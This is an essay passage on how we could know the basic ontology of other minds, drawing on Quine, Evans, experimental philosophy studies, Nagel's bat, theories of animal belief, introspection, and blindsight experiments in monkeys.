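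In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine gives an example from Japanese. To say "five oxen", a speaker uses a numeral, a short word called a classifier, and a word for ox. One can take the word for ox to apply to individual oxen and treat the classifier as part of the numeral, making a special form of "five" for counting animals. Or one can take the word for ox to apply to cattle in general, as "gold" applies to gold, and treat the classifier as dividing the cattle into units, as "head" does in "five head of cattle". The whole phrase means the same on both analyses, but on the second the word for ox is closer to Strawson's "cat".

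Quine admits that any sensible linguist will choose "rabbit". People are likely to have a short word for a lasting object that moves as a whole against its background. But he regards this as a rule the linguist brings to the work, not something the linguist discovers about the villagers.

He also thinks the problem arises in our own language. When the woman says there are two tables in the room, we can take "table" to apply to undetached table parts and "two" to count them by the table they belong to. Everything she says about tables then fits an ontology that contains left halves and legs but no tables. Eli Hirsch has raised a similar possibility about infants, who do not yet have words.

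### Evans's reply

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans answered that Quine had considered too little of the villagers' language. Quine concentrated on "gavagai" and on the words for identity and number. But speakers also combine "gavagai" with descriptions such as "white", and they deny things as well as assert them. For Evans, these combinations justify saying that a word applies to rabbits and not to something else.

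The villagers will not use "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, they should, because the tail is a white rabbit part. Negation provides a similar test. When the linguist points at the one black foot of a white rabbit, they reject "This gavagai is not white". In both cases they judge the colour of the whole animal, as they would if they were talking about rabbits.

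The same evidence counts against a feature-placing translation, on which "white gavagai" reports only that white and rabbit are both here. When a brown rabbit sits in the snow, both features are present, but the villagers refuse to say "white gavagai". Restricting the report to the space the rabbit fills doesn't help, because white and rabbit coincide exactly at the brown rabbit's white tail. Descriptions that involve time count against translating "gavagai" as "rabbit stage". The villagers may say that a gavagai was thin in spring and is fat now, which isn't true of any momentary stage.

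A defender of Quine can adjust the translation again, so that the villagers' word for "white" means "part of a white rabbit". The white tail of a brown rabbit is not part of a white rabbit, so the villagers are right to deny that it is a "white gavagai". But they also call huts and clouds white, so the translation must also cover "part of a white hut" and "part of a white cloud". "Part of a white thing" won't work, because the tip of the tail is part of a white thing, the tail. He has to specify that the white thing is a whole rabbit, hut or cloud.

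With enough of these adjustments, the rival translation fits everything the villagers say, so Evans's argument against it depends on what we want from a translation, not on a false prediction. Quine wants a translation to fit the villagers' dispositions to agree and disagree, as the rival does, but Evans wants it to help explain how they understand sentences they have never heard before. On the rival translation, a villager who wants to know whether to call an ear "white" must identify the rabbit it belongs to and check that rabbit's colour. The difference between one part and another never affects what she says, so there seems to be no reason to think that she is talking about parts.

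Evans's argument is more convincing for the study of naive metaphysics, because someone who asks what a mind takes the world to contain already wants to explain what its owner says and does, not just summarize it. But his test separates only candidates that differ in their properties, as rabbits and rabbit parts differ in size and often in colour. An ordinary description would not reveal any difference between a rabbit and the bundle of that rabbit's properties, so the dispute between the bundle theory and the substratum theory is as hard to settle by listening to people as by looking at tomatoes.

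The test also requires the villagers to use "gavagai" in many complex sentences, with negation and tense, and to use those sentences consistently. If a villager called the white-tailed rabbit a white gavagai on some days and not on others, the linguist could not tell which translation her answers supported.

### Whose Gödel?

Philosophers used to assume that people's judgements about such cases were fairly uniform. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have tested this by giving short stories to people with no training in philosophy.

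The significance of a disagreement about an imagined case depends on the case's purpose. Fischer and Sytsma (2022), in *Projects and Methods of Experimental Philosophy*, distinguish a "material" use of such cases, which aims at truths about the world, from a "formal" use, which aims to analyse concepts. Two groups that disagree about what knowledge really is can't both be right, but both may be describing their own concepts correctly. The study of naive metaphysics belongs with the formal use, so it can tolerate differences between cultures, although Strawson's "massive central core" of shared concepts might turn out smaller than he supposed. It is a much more serious problem if a person's answer depends on the wording of the story or the day she reads it.

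The best-known test concerns names. The descriptivist theory holds that a name refers to whoever best fits the description that speakers associate with it. The causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke proposed in the 1970s, holds that it refers to the person who originally received the name, as long as a chain of speakers connects that person with the present use. Kripke supported his theory with a story about the logician Kurt Gödel. In the story, all that most people believe about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Descriptivism implies that people who say "Gödel" are then talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they plainly are not, and most philosophers agreed.

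Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, suspected that this judgement depended partly on culture. Earlier psychological research suggested that Westerners pay more attention to causes when they classify things, while East Asians pay more attention to similarities. The researchers gave four stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Two stories followed the Gödel case, one of them with a Chinese astronomer in Gödel's place. The other two followed Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which a legend about a real person grows until nothing in it is true of him. Students scored one point for each answer that fitted Kripke's theory, for a total of 0 to 2 on each pair.

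| Average score out of 2 | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah stories | 1.23 | 1.32 |

About 57% of the Western answers and 32% of the Chinese answers to the Gödel stories agreed with Kripke. The groups did not differ significantly on the Jonah stories. The researchers suggest that those stories may have been too long, or that students in both groups were reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about nobody.

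The difference on the Gödel stories has held up reasonably well. In pooled results from studies that kept the original design, Westerners gave Kripke's answer 55% of the time and East Asians 36%, though the figures vary a lot between studies. Critics object that the question is ambiguous, because the person John is "talking about" could mean the person he has in mind or the person the name refers to in his language. Some researchers have reworded the question to make clear that participants should answer from their own better-informed point of view, which seems to raise the share of Kripke-style answers in both groups.

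The disagreement within each group matters more for Casati's first complaint. Machery and colleagues call it a "very live possibility" that one person might side with Kripke on some occasions and with the descriptivists on others. Their published figures give this some support. Each student could score only 0, 1 or 2 on the Gödel stories, so the averages and standard deviations imply that about a fifth of each group scored 1, giving a Kripke-style answer to one story and a descriptivist answer to the other. The two stories had the same structure, and the students answered them a few minutes apart. Some of these students may have misread a story, but this is the kind of instability Casati had in mind.

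Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, think that researchers should not ask for such judgements. They instead test how people use names, through elicited production, in which the experimenter sets up a situation that gets participants to produce the relevant words. They report that the results count decisively against classical description theories. The difference between using a word and judging how it is used also matters for naive metaphysics, because the woman with the tables is an expert at talking about tables but may not know what "table" refers to in a philosopher's story.

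Disagreement about what a word refers to doesn't show that people divide up the world differently. A student who says that "Gödel" refers to Schmidt and one who says that it refers to Gödel both take the world to contain two men and a manuscript. But their disagreement threatens arguments that use a theory of reference as a premise. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues recommend that philosophers stop deriving philosophical conclusions from such theories, because the theories rest on intuitions that vary both across and within cultures. One argument of this type is that people's naive metaphysics must contain whole objects because their word "table" refers to whole objects.

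### When do people say that things make up a whole?

In other experiments, researchers ask people about objects directly. Rose and Schaffer (2017), in *Folk Mereology is Teleological*, investigated when ordinary people think several things compose one further thing. They suspected that purpose mattered, which was not part of any leading philosophical theory of composition.

In one story, two rival politicians shake hands. Andy says they have not created a new object by doing so, and Liz says they have. Participants marked their view on a scale from 1 ("Andy is right") to 7 ("Liz is right"). Other participants read a version in which the pair were also modelling for a sculpture of the handshake. The other stories followed a similar plan. A researcher joins two unfamiliar objects called "gollywags", and in one version they make a good back support. He glues two mice together, and in one version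 the pair sniff out explosives better than a dog. An avalanche scatters rocks over a man's lawn, and in some versions he decides they look beautiful where they are or arranges them himself.

| Story | Answers analysed | Average without a purpose | Average with a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 55 | 2.48 | 4.86 |
| Gollywags | 115 | 3.85 | 5.15 |
| Glued mice | 204 | 3.00 | 4.70 |
| Rocks on the lawn | 169 | 3.05 | 5.05 if he leaves them, 5.84 if he arranges them |

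Purpose made a clear difference every time. In the gollywag study, however, people were no more willing to say that there was a new object when the researcher superglued the gollywags together than when he merely put them in contact. In a further study with 68 usable answers, a man tied two ropes together to drag away a water heater. When the heater moved, 63% said he had made a single, unified object, compared with 36% when it stayed put.

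If these answers reveal people's naive metaphysics, it differs from the one Casati describes, which favours whole objects. Rocks scattered over a lawn are not in one piece, yet people who read that the man had arranged them mostly agreed that they composed something. By the same reasoning, the sum of the two tables might become a thing once the woman had a use for it.

A universalist would also deny that the handshake created a new object, because she thinks the two politicians made up an object all along. Perhaps ordinary people agree with her and just don't mention objects that have no use. To test this, Rose and Schaffer gave 33 people a version in which Andy says that there has always been a "Sally-Tom hybrid", scattered before the handshake and after it, although nobody usually talks about it. Liz replies that there is no such thing. Participants still tended to side with Liz.

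### Do the answers express what people think?

Korman and Carmichael (2017), in *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?*, accept the results but doubt that purpose explains them. In nearly all the stories with a purpose, somebody also intends to make something of a particular kind, such as a back support or a rock garden, and people may be responding to that intention. Someone can have such an intention without a purpose, as when a child stacks her stuffed animals into an "animal pyramid" and insists that it isn't for anything. Korman and Carmichael recommend testing a case like this, which nobody has yet put to participants.

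They also think that participants may have pictured different things. Someone who reads only that a researcher glued two mice together might imagine one mouse's tail stuck to the other's belly and both thrashing about. Someone who reads that the pair can find explosives probably imagines two mice running side by side like one eight-legged animal. The second pair looks more like a single thing, regardless of its purpose.

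The wording of the handshake story is also a problem. The narrator says that the politicians will be "providing a model for the sculpture", which suggests that together they make up one thing, a model. Cohnitz and Häggqvist point out, in discussing counterexamples, that the description of an imagined case should leave the outcome open, as the set-up of a laboratory experiment does. The handshake story does not quite do this, because it already describes the politicians as a model.

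Korman and Carmichael's most serious doubt is whether the answers express intuitions at all. Someone who has never studied philosophy may have no view on whether two people shaking hands compose an object. She may look for the better argument in the story, notice that Liz mentions the sculpture while Andy says only that contact is not enough, and choose Liz. The spread of answers makes this plausible. Of the 28 people who read about the sculpture, 15 chose 3, 4 or 5, near the middle of the scale, and only six were sure that Liz was right. They were less convinced than their average answer of 4.86 suggests.

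In *Cognitive Science for the Revisionary Metaphysician*, Rose replies that this last objection would apply to almost any claim about what ordinary people find intuitive, including those philosophers make without collecting data. He also cites a study as evidence against the idea that intentions explain the results. In both versions of the study's story, a hiker smashes a glowing rock containing microorganisms into three pieces, without setting out to make anything. People thought the rock had survived if the microorganisms could then reach their food and the glow returned, but not if the microorganisms died and the rock went dark.

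That study gives Rose limited support because it concerns when a thing lasts, not when several things make up one thing. He also grants that he did not measure what participants thought the hiker intended. The animal pyramid would test the disputed cases more directly.

Korman and Carmichael also deny that these intuitions deserve debunking, but that dispute doesn't affect naive metaphysics, since a person's view of the world is still their view if it is mistaken. It does matter, however, whether participants had a view before they read the story. "Compose a new object" is a philosopher's phrase, and participants who chose the middle of the scale may have been making up their minds for the first time.

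### Knobe's case for stability

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, thinks the field's reputation for showing that intuitions are unstable is out of date. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cites thirty studies in which a surprising pattern of judgements, first found in one group of people, also appeared in others. He has since argued that intuitions are similarly robust across the circumstances in which people answer.

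His best-known result shows what he means by a pattern. In 2003 he told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Few philosophers would have predicted this contrast, and researchers have also found it among speakers of other languages.

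Judgements about reference seem to be an exception. A comment on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* links to two papers that replicate the finding that judgements about names differ across cultures. One exception is no reason to distrust every judgement about words. Given Knobe's survey, it is unreasonable to assume by default that a judgement will vary.

Knobe shows that groups resemble each other, which is compatible with Casati's complaint that a single speaker's answers vary. A group can produce the same percentages year after year while many of its members change their answers. Most of the studies Knobe discusses concern morality, knowledge and free will, not what counts as an object. Even perfect agreement would not solve Quine's problem, because the villagers' answers about gavagai would still fit all three translations.

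The evidence needed to answer Casati on composition does not yet exist. Rose and Schaffer's participants each read one story and answered once. Researchers would have to question the same person again some weeks later, preferably in different words, to learn whether she has a settled view about when things make up a whole.

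## Why do both methods do worse when the mind is not human?

A psychologist who doubts someone's answer about the glued mice can rephrase the question, but a bat can't tell us how the room with the two tables appears to it, and it has no word for a table. To use either method on a bat, a person has to start from her own case. She can imagine how the room would seem if she were the bat, or look for an English sentence that says what the bat takes to be there. Any mistake she makes about her own experience or words will carry over, and she may also go wrong in comparing herself with the bat.

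### Empathy

Casati thinks it is harder to find out what an alien system represents than to find out what a foreigner's words refer to. Quine's linguist can learn the villagers' language. He can also imagine standing where a villager stands as the rabbit runs past, and use what he would notice to interpret what she does. Casati calls this empathetic simulation, and says it is justified only insofar as we recognise the other as a member of our own species. People also empathise with things outside their species, but Casati remarks in a note that this can be a mistake, since we can empathise even with a pebble.

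He doesn't explain why the limit should be the species. Presumably simulation works only if the two minds would respond to the same situation in roughly the same way, and members of one species usually have similar minds. If so, the limit should depend on how similar the minds are, and species is only a rough guide to that. It is hard to imagine being some humans, such as a person deaf and blind from birth. And a chimpanzee's eyes are so like ours that a guess about how a table looks to it should count as some evidence.

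Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to be a Bat?*, treats similarity as a matter of degree and chooses an animal that is not very similar to us. He assumes that bats are conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They make rapid, high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare these with the echoes to judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as finely as we do by sight. But Nagel holds that sonar does not work like any human sense, and that we have no reason to think it feels like anything we can imagine.

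If a person imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day, Nagel says, she learns only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Adding to her experience or taking parts away won't help, because she has only human experience to work with. At best she can form a "schematic conception". She can say that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger.

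Nagel concedes in a note that imagination may reach further than he supposes, since some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000) discuss human echolocation in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* In a later chapter, *Human Echolocation*, they ask the reader to hold the book up, read a sentence aloud and listen for where the book is, then move it away and listen to the empty space. If this works, ordinary people have an experience a little like the bat's. But Schwitzgebel and Gordon agree with Nagel that most people know very little about what echolocating is like. People who can't describe their own faint experience of echolocation will have trouble using it to work out what a bat's is like.

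Nagel's argument is a weaker objection to studying naive metaphysics than to studying how experiences feel. A man blind from birth can't imagine how a brown table looks, but he can know that sighted people see tables as separate solid things. Nagel suggests that we might describe the structure of an experience without being able to imagine having it. A schematic conception of a bat's experience would be enough to study its naive metaphysics if it included whether sonar presents two tables, one scattered thing, or only hardness at various places.

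Imagination fills in this detail without evidence. A woman who imagines flying round the dark room by sonar will still imagine two tables, heard instead of seen, because she already thinks of the room as containing them.

### Senses that serve the animal's needs

The philosopher Kathleen Akins argues that an animal's senses may guide it very well without representing objects at all. On what she calls the traditional view, senses are like measuring instruments, and the mind builds its conception of the world from their readings. *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states* (Akins, 1996) uses our sense of temperature as a counterexample, and *Closing the Representational Gap* (Parchment, 2016) goes through her example in detail.

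Unlike thermometers, the receptors in our skin can respond differently to the same temperature. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same lukewarm bowl, the hand from the cold water feels warmer. The mixture of receptors also varies over the body. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, and the lips have almost only cold receptors.

Skin also differs from a thermometer in responding unequally to equal changes in temperature. Someone who wades slowly into a cold lake feels the water much more sharply at her stomach than at her feet, although it is just as cold at both. A cold receptor's firing rate also doesn't rise steadily with temperature. It is similar at the two ends of the receptor's range, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

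Finally, unlike a thermometer, our receptors respond disproportionately to extreme temperatures. The head is also more sensitive to cold than the feet are.

These are useful to an animal, though they would be faults in a thermometer. A rapid change in skin temperature can be dangerous whatever the temperature is, and the brain needs more protection than the toes. The signal from the scalp is closer to "too cold up here" than to a number of degrees. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because their signals depend on the animal's own interests. She separates the sensory-motor project of getting the animal to act appropriately from the ontological project of forming a conception of a stable and orderly world. An animal could be good at the first without attempting the second, for example by backing out of a lake without representing a lake.

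A defender of the traditional view can answer that later processing may correct the distortions. If the brain allows for where a receptor is and what temperature it has adapted to, the combined signals may track the temperature of the water. Humans also have these receptors and still think of a lake as a cold thing that will be there tomorrow. The example therefore shows that we can't credit an animal with an ontology of objects just because its senses serve it well, but it can't show that an animal with narcissistic senses lacks one.

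In an earlier paper, *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), Akins applied this kind of reasoning to Nagel's bat. She imagines a tiny pilot, the "wingflapper", who flies the bat from a control panel inside its head. The dials show a target's distance and direction, how fast the bat is going and whether the target would make a good snack. Each dial stands for a real region of the bat's auditory cortex. The wingflapper can't see out, but he can fly the bat by following simple rules, such as turning sharply upwards when a dial shows something large ahead. A simple control system could follow the same rules, so the bat doesn't need a pilot. Akins concludes that the bat probably doesn't use sonar to represent the objects around it, and that it may have no point of view at all. Such a bat could cross the room without touching either table and without representing them as objects.

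She offers this as a reasonable reading of the evidence, not as a proof. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* disputes this reading, arguing that a fuller look at what bats can do gives good grounds for thinking that they represent their surroundings and are conscious. But someone who imagines being the bat will imagine two tables whichever account is right. Only evidence about bats can decide between the accounts, and that evidence makes the imagining unnecessary.

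### Fido, the cat and the bone

Sentences about what an animal thinks raise a similar problem, because we word them in human language. Suppose a dog, Fido, chases a cat up a tree and stands there barking. We naturally say that Fido believes the cat is in the tree. The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that we are entitled to say this, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets out his reasons.

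One reason is that too many sentences could describe what a dog believes. Fido may believe that the small furry object is in the tree, or that it is in the tallest object in the yard. Such differences matter with people. Sam may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general did, if he doesn't know they were the same man. We find out which he believes by listening to him, but Davidson thinks nothing in a dog's behaviour could justify distinctions this fine.

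Davidson also argues that a belief is about a cat only if the believer has many other beliefs about cats and related things, though there is no fixed list. Fido would have to believe, for example, that cats are animals, that they can move about freely, and that they are three-dimensional objects that last through changes. Davidson thinks that only speech could give us adequate grounds for attributing such beliefs to him. Without these beliefs, we can't say that Fido's belief is about a cat and not about undetached cat parts, the surface of a cat or a stage in a cat's history.

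Quine raised the same alternatives for "gavagai", but Fido's case is harder, because Evans's reply relied on how the villagers combine words and deny things, and Fido does neither. Using the sentence about the cat as evidence of Fido's naive metaphysics would also be circular. According to Davidson, Fido can't believe anything about a cat unless he believes, among other things, that cats are lasting three-dimensional objects. We would therefore have to know that Fido's world contains such objects before we could say that he believes something about a cat.

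Davidson went further and argued that an animal without language has no beliefs at all. Anyone who believes there is a coin in her pocket will be surprised to find the pocket empty. On his view, being surprised requires realising that her earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language. Peter Carruthers replies that surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a clash between "there is a coin" and "there is no coin", and then widens the eyes and heightens alertness. The mechanism doesn't have to represent either of these as a belief. This seems right, so Davidson's stronger conclusion doesn't follow, although it is still hard to say what Fido believes.

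*Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979) illustrates that difficulty with a different example. Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the back yard, then runs out and paws at the exact spot. It seems obvious that he believes there is a bone there. But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the bones of the middle ear and the collarbone of a blue whale. He would happily chew a plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain to him that it wasn't real. If a human were this ignorant, we would not say that she had any beliefs about bones.

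The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that we don't know enough about dogs, and that generations of work by animal psychologists might reveal exactly what they believe. Stich asks us to imagine that the psychologists have finished, and have a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that trigger Fido's bone-recognising behaviour. We still can't say that Fido believes there is a bone in front of him. Nor can we say that he believes there is an object with all the properties on the list, since only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. Stich concludes that we can state what someone believes only if her beliefs on the subject form a network much like our own. Davidson instead requires her beliefs to be mostly true.

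Stich's example may be less damaging for basic kinds than for bones. The word "bone" implies a lot of anatomy that Fido will never learn. "Thing that is still there when I can't see it" implies much less, and his digging suggests that he might have something like that idea. We could be unable to say what Fido takes the buried thing to be and still be right that he takes it to be a thing. But his digging also fits a feature-placing description, on which he expects only that there is bone at that place, in the way that there might be gold there. Davidson's argument is therefore a bigger problem than Stich's for the study of naive metaphysics, because Davidson's rival descriptions differ over the basic kind of thing that Fido is thinking about.

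### Thoughts that may not fit sentences

Nobody has managed to state an animal's thoughts precisely. Davidson and Stich attribute this to the animal's lack of suitable beliefs. Beck (2013), in *Why we can't say what animals think*, considers four other explanations. Researchers may not have had enough time. We may be unable to find out what animals think because they can't speak. Their thoughts may have unfamiliar contents that we lack words for. Or their thoughts may have a format that isn't like language, which Beck thinks is the most likely explanation.

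In *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (2019), Beck compares putting an animal's thoughts into words to putting the *Mona Lisa* into words. "A woman is smiling slightly" is true to the painting but leaves most of it out. A minutely detailed description of the canvas leaves out much less, but Beck says it isn't a translation of the painting either. His point is that animals don't think in anything like our sentences, not that they think in pictures. One of his examples is Sarah, a research chimpanzee who learned a rudimentary language but never mastered the grammar that three-year-old children pick up easily. Beck considers the evidence that Sarah could think to be strong, but says we can state her thoughts only approximately.

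Some philosophers think animals may have sentence-like thoughts. As Starzak and Newen note in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, followers of Jerry Fodor hold that thinking takes place in an inner language, which an animal could have without being able to speak. One objection is that if Fido's thought that he is chasing a cat were built like a sentence, he should also be able to swap its parts and think that a cat is chasing him, and perhaps he can't.

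If Beck is right about the format, some questions about an animal's ontology may have no answer. Our sentences separate a thing from what we say about it, as in "the table is brown", but a map doesn't have to. Suppose a chimpanzee finds its way round a room with something like a map, on which two brown patches mark where it can't walk. We can ask whether the patches mean "there are two brown things here" or "it is brown and solid in two places", but these are different kinds of sentence, and the map may contain nothing that corresponds to the difference. The map still shows two patches, so an approximate description could be right about how many separate items the animal distinguishes without settling whether it treats them as things or as features.

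### Does a thought we can't state still have a content?

None of these arguments shows that animals' minds are empty. Nagel asks us to imagine intelligent Martians trying to work out what it is like to be human. The structure of their minds might make this impossible. If they concluded that being human was not like anything precise, we would know they were wrong, and we would make the same mistake if we concluded this about bats.

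Stich makes a similar point about belief. A scientist in the distant future might explain a theory so unlike anything we know that we couldn't state any of his beliefs about it, but he would plainly have some. Likewise, a dog's inner states could interact with its desires and perceptions as beliefs do, even though no English sentence expresses them. Stich borrows his answer to the question in his title from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He doubts that our ordinary concept of belief settles whether to call such states beliefs.

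Another reply is that Davidson's standard is too strict. No two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so if they had to, no two people could have beliefs about the same cat. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore treat this as a reason to reject the theory. Davidson can say that a large overlap is enough, but he then has to specify how large it must be and explain why a dog's overlap with us falls short.

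These replies show that an animal may have a definite naive metaphysics that we can't express, but they don't help us find out what it is. Davidson could accept them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he offered his argument about rival sentences as a reason to be less confident about what we attribute to animals, not as proof that they can't think.

### How far does kinship reach?

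Shared ancestry offers some evidence that the minds of other animals resemble ours. Stich observes that we explain a man's trip to the refrigerator by saying that he wanted a beer and believed there was one inside, and that we explain a dog's behaviour in the same way. Because humans and the higher animals are so closely related, he finds it hard to believe that such explanations could be true of us and false of them. Darwin argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human being, and that countless small steps fill the wider gap.

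The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) adds that natural selection should produce differences as well as similarities. Darwin's finches share an ancestor, but their beaks differ because they eat different food. Minds that evolved under different pressures should also differ. Shared ancestry therefore best supports an inference from one species' mind to another's when both species have inherited the same mechanism and still use it for the same purpose.

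John Searle argues directly from mechanisms. Our eyes and skin cause experiences in us through processes in the brain. Many animals have similar organs, and we assume that these work in similar ways, so we infer that they cause similar experiences. But no animal's brain is exactly like a human one, and Searle's argument includes no standard for how similar it must be. He can't settle this by looking at the animal's behaviour, because he holds that behaviour counts as evidence of experience only if we already know that relevantly similar processes produce it.

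*Zoomorphism*, a paper about inferences from animals to humans, recommends a more modest use of shared mechanisms. Researchers first found mirror neurons by recording from single cells in rhesus monkeys. These neurons respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. The discovery gave researchers a good hypothesis about human brains, which they could then test on people with brain scans and other methods, but it would have been rash to conclude from the monkey recordings alone that human brains work in the same way. The same caution makes sense for inferences from humans to animals.

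Apes have eyes and visual brains much like ours, inherited from fairly recent common ancestors, and like us they have to climb on things and pick them up. So it is reasonable to start from the hypothesis that a chimpanzee sees two separate tables, and then look for experiments that could prove it wrong. Imagination and English sentences are useful sources of such hypotheses, though the *Mona Lisa* problem may limit how precisely anyone can state them.

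Bats are mammals, as we are, and Nagel accepts that they have more familiar senses besides sonar. Our kinship with them gives some support to guesses about what they see. It gives hardly any to guesses about what their sonar presents, because bats developed sonar after their ancestors and ours had separated, which leaves no shared mechanism to reason from. Their sonar might still separate the tables from the floor as our vision does, because both species have to avoid the furniture in the same room. But they would have arrived at that solution separately, and we would need evidence from bats to know that this had happened.

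Kinship supports comparisons between corresponding parts of minds, so it doesn't show that the unconscious systems in a person's head work like her conscious thought. It gives us reason to think that the early stages of her vision work like those of her neighbour, or even of a chimpanzee. But these stages are a different mechanism from her conscious thought and have a different job, so we can't infer from kinship that they divide up the room in the same way. She can't empathise with them either, since she has no experience of their workings to imagine from.

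Her words don't help much more. She has all the beliefs about tables that Davidson could require, but her early vision makes little use of them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of the arrowheads at its ends, and it still looks longer after she has measured both. If her beliefs don't affect what a visual process does, they can hardly settle whether that process represents a table, the surface of a table or an edge at a certain place.

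## What if the non-human mind makes the report itself?

If a bat could report how the room with the two tables seems to it, nobody would need to imagine being a bat. Bats can't report this, but experimenters have taught monkeys to signal whether something is there or whether they remember it, and language models answer questions about themselves in fluent English. Such a report reveals how a mind represents the world only if the mind can represent its own states, and the human way of doing so may be one of many.

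In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) set out to map the possible ways of introspecting, in both natural and artificial minds. They define introspection as a process by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour as it acts. The definition is deliberately broad, covering a man who notices that he is shouting and concludes that he is angry, and a creature that represents its mental states without recognising them as mental. It leaves out a scientist who learns about her own mind from a brain scan, because with present technology she wouldn't have the results in time to act on them.

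### The forms introspection could take

Kammerer and Frankish imagine adding introspection to a simple mind that has perceptions, beliefs and desires but doesn't represent those states. An engineer who did this would have to decide how directly the new device detects the states it represents. A mercury thermometer responds directly to temperature, whereas the number on a phone's weather app is the result of a long chain of steps. She would also have to choose between an output like a belief, built from concepts that can recombine, and one more like a sensation. Finally, she would have to decide how far learning and intention could change how the device works.

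Most theories of human introspection fit somewhere among these options, but some combinations match no existing theory. For example, a creature might detect its own anger through an unconscious system that monitors its raised voice and other people's frightened faces, then makes it see the color red. Its introspection would be indirect, and the output would be a sensation.

The engineer must also give the device a repertoire, meaning the differences among mental states that it registers and what it takes those states to be. Kammerer and Frankish describe three imaginary creatures with unfamiliar repertoires. In the room with the two tables, the "phenomenalist", which classes all its states as basic feelings, might report state X when it faces one table and state Y when it faces both. The "neuralist" would report activity in various parts of its brain. The "controller", which registers only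 what its states enable it to do, would report that it could now put down a cup. All three reports could be accurate, and we still wouldn't know whether the creature perceives two tables or brownness in two places. For its report to settle this, its repertoire would have to include what its states represent, in enough detail to distinguish the two descriptions.

Real animals may lack such a repertoire. Kammerer and Frankish draw on research into how chimpanzees understand one another to suggest that a chimpanzee might represent its own seeing as a relation to the fruit in front of it, but not as a state whose content could be false. It could then notice that it sees the fruit without being able to consider how it represents the fruit.

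A mind might also have several introspective devices that don't pool their results. Kammerer and Frankish think this could suit artificial systems that are vulnerable to attack, because they may benefit from more than one independent monitor. Separate devices would complicate the study of naive metaphysics, because their reports could conflict even if each was correct about the part of the mind it monitored. This could happen if one part represents objects and another represents features at places, as Casati supposes of vision and movement.

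### Monkeys that can signal "nothing there"

In blindsight, some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the main area where signals from the eyes reach the brain's outer layer, can respond correctly to things they say they can't see. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes a patient, G.Y., who could trace the path of a moving target with his hand although it was in the blind half of his visual field. In one test, he used two keys to report which way a spot had moved and two more to report whether he had experienced anything at all. When the spot was faint, he usually got the direction right while reporting that he had experienced nothing.

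Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig (1995) looked for the same split in rhesus monkeys that had lost this area on one side of the brain. Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, describes their two tasks. In one, a monkey touched a square in the centre of a screen, a light flashed in one of the four corners, and touching that corner earned a reward. The monkeys chose correctly more than 90% of the time even when the light fell in the affected half of their view. The other task included trials with no flash, where the correct response was to touch a white square that stayed on the screen. When a light flashed in the affected half, the monkeys consistently touched the white square, as if nothing had appeared.

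Mole and Kelly objected that the monkeys may have seen the flashes consciously in one task and missed them in the other. The rule "touch what flashes, or the white square if nothing does" is more demanding than "touch what flashes", and remembering it might have narrowed the monkeys' attention. Allen-Hermanson still thinks blindsight is the better explanation, partly because damage to this part of the brain is unlikely to disturb working memory, but he accepts that the experiments do not establish it.

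Yoshida and Isa add in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015) that the white square was visible in only one of the tasks and that the monkeys did the two tasks months apart. They ran a better-controlled version with two Japanese macaques. The targets were identical in both tasks, and the monkeys did both tasks in the same session. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, a target appeared on only 30% of trials, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still when there was none.

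A monkey that guesses between two places will be right half the time. So if it chooses correctly on 93.8% of trials, it probably located the target on 87.6% and guessed correctly on half of the rest. If it noticed targets just as often in the yes-no task, it should have looked at the right place on about 87.6% of the trials with a target.

| Monkey and target | Correct in forced choice | Expected in yes-no task | Actual in yes-no task |
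|---|---|---|---|
| T, affected half of view | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, affected half of view | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, dim target in normal half | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, dim target in normal half | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

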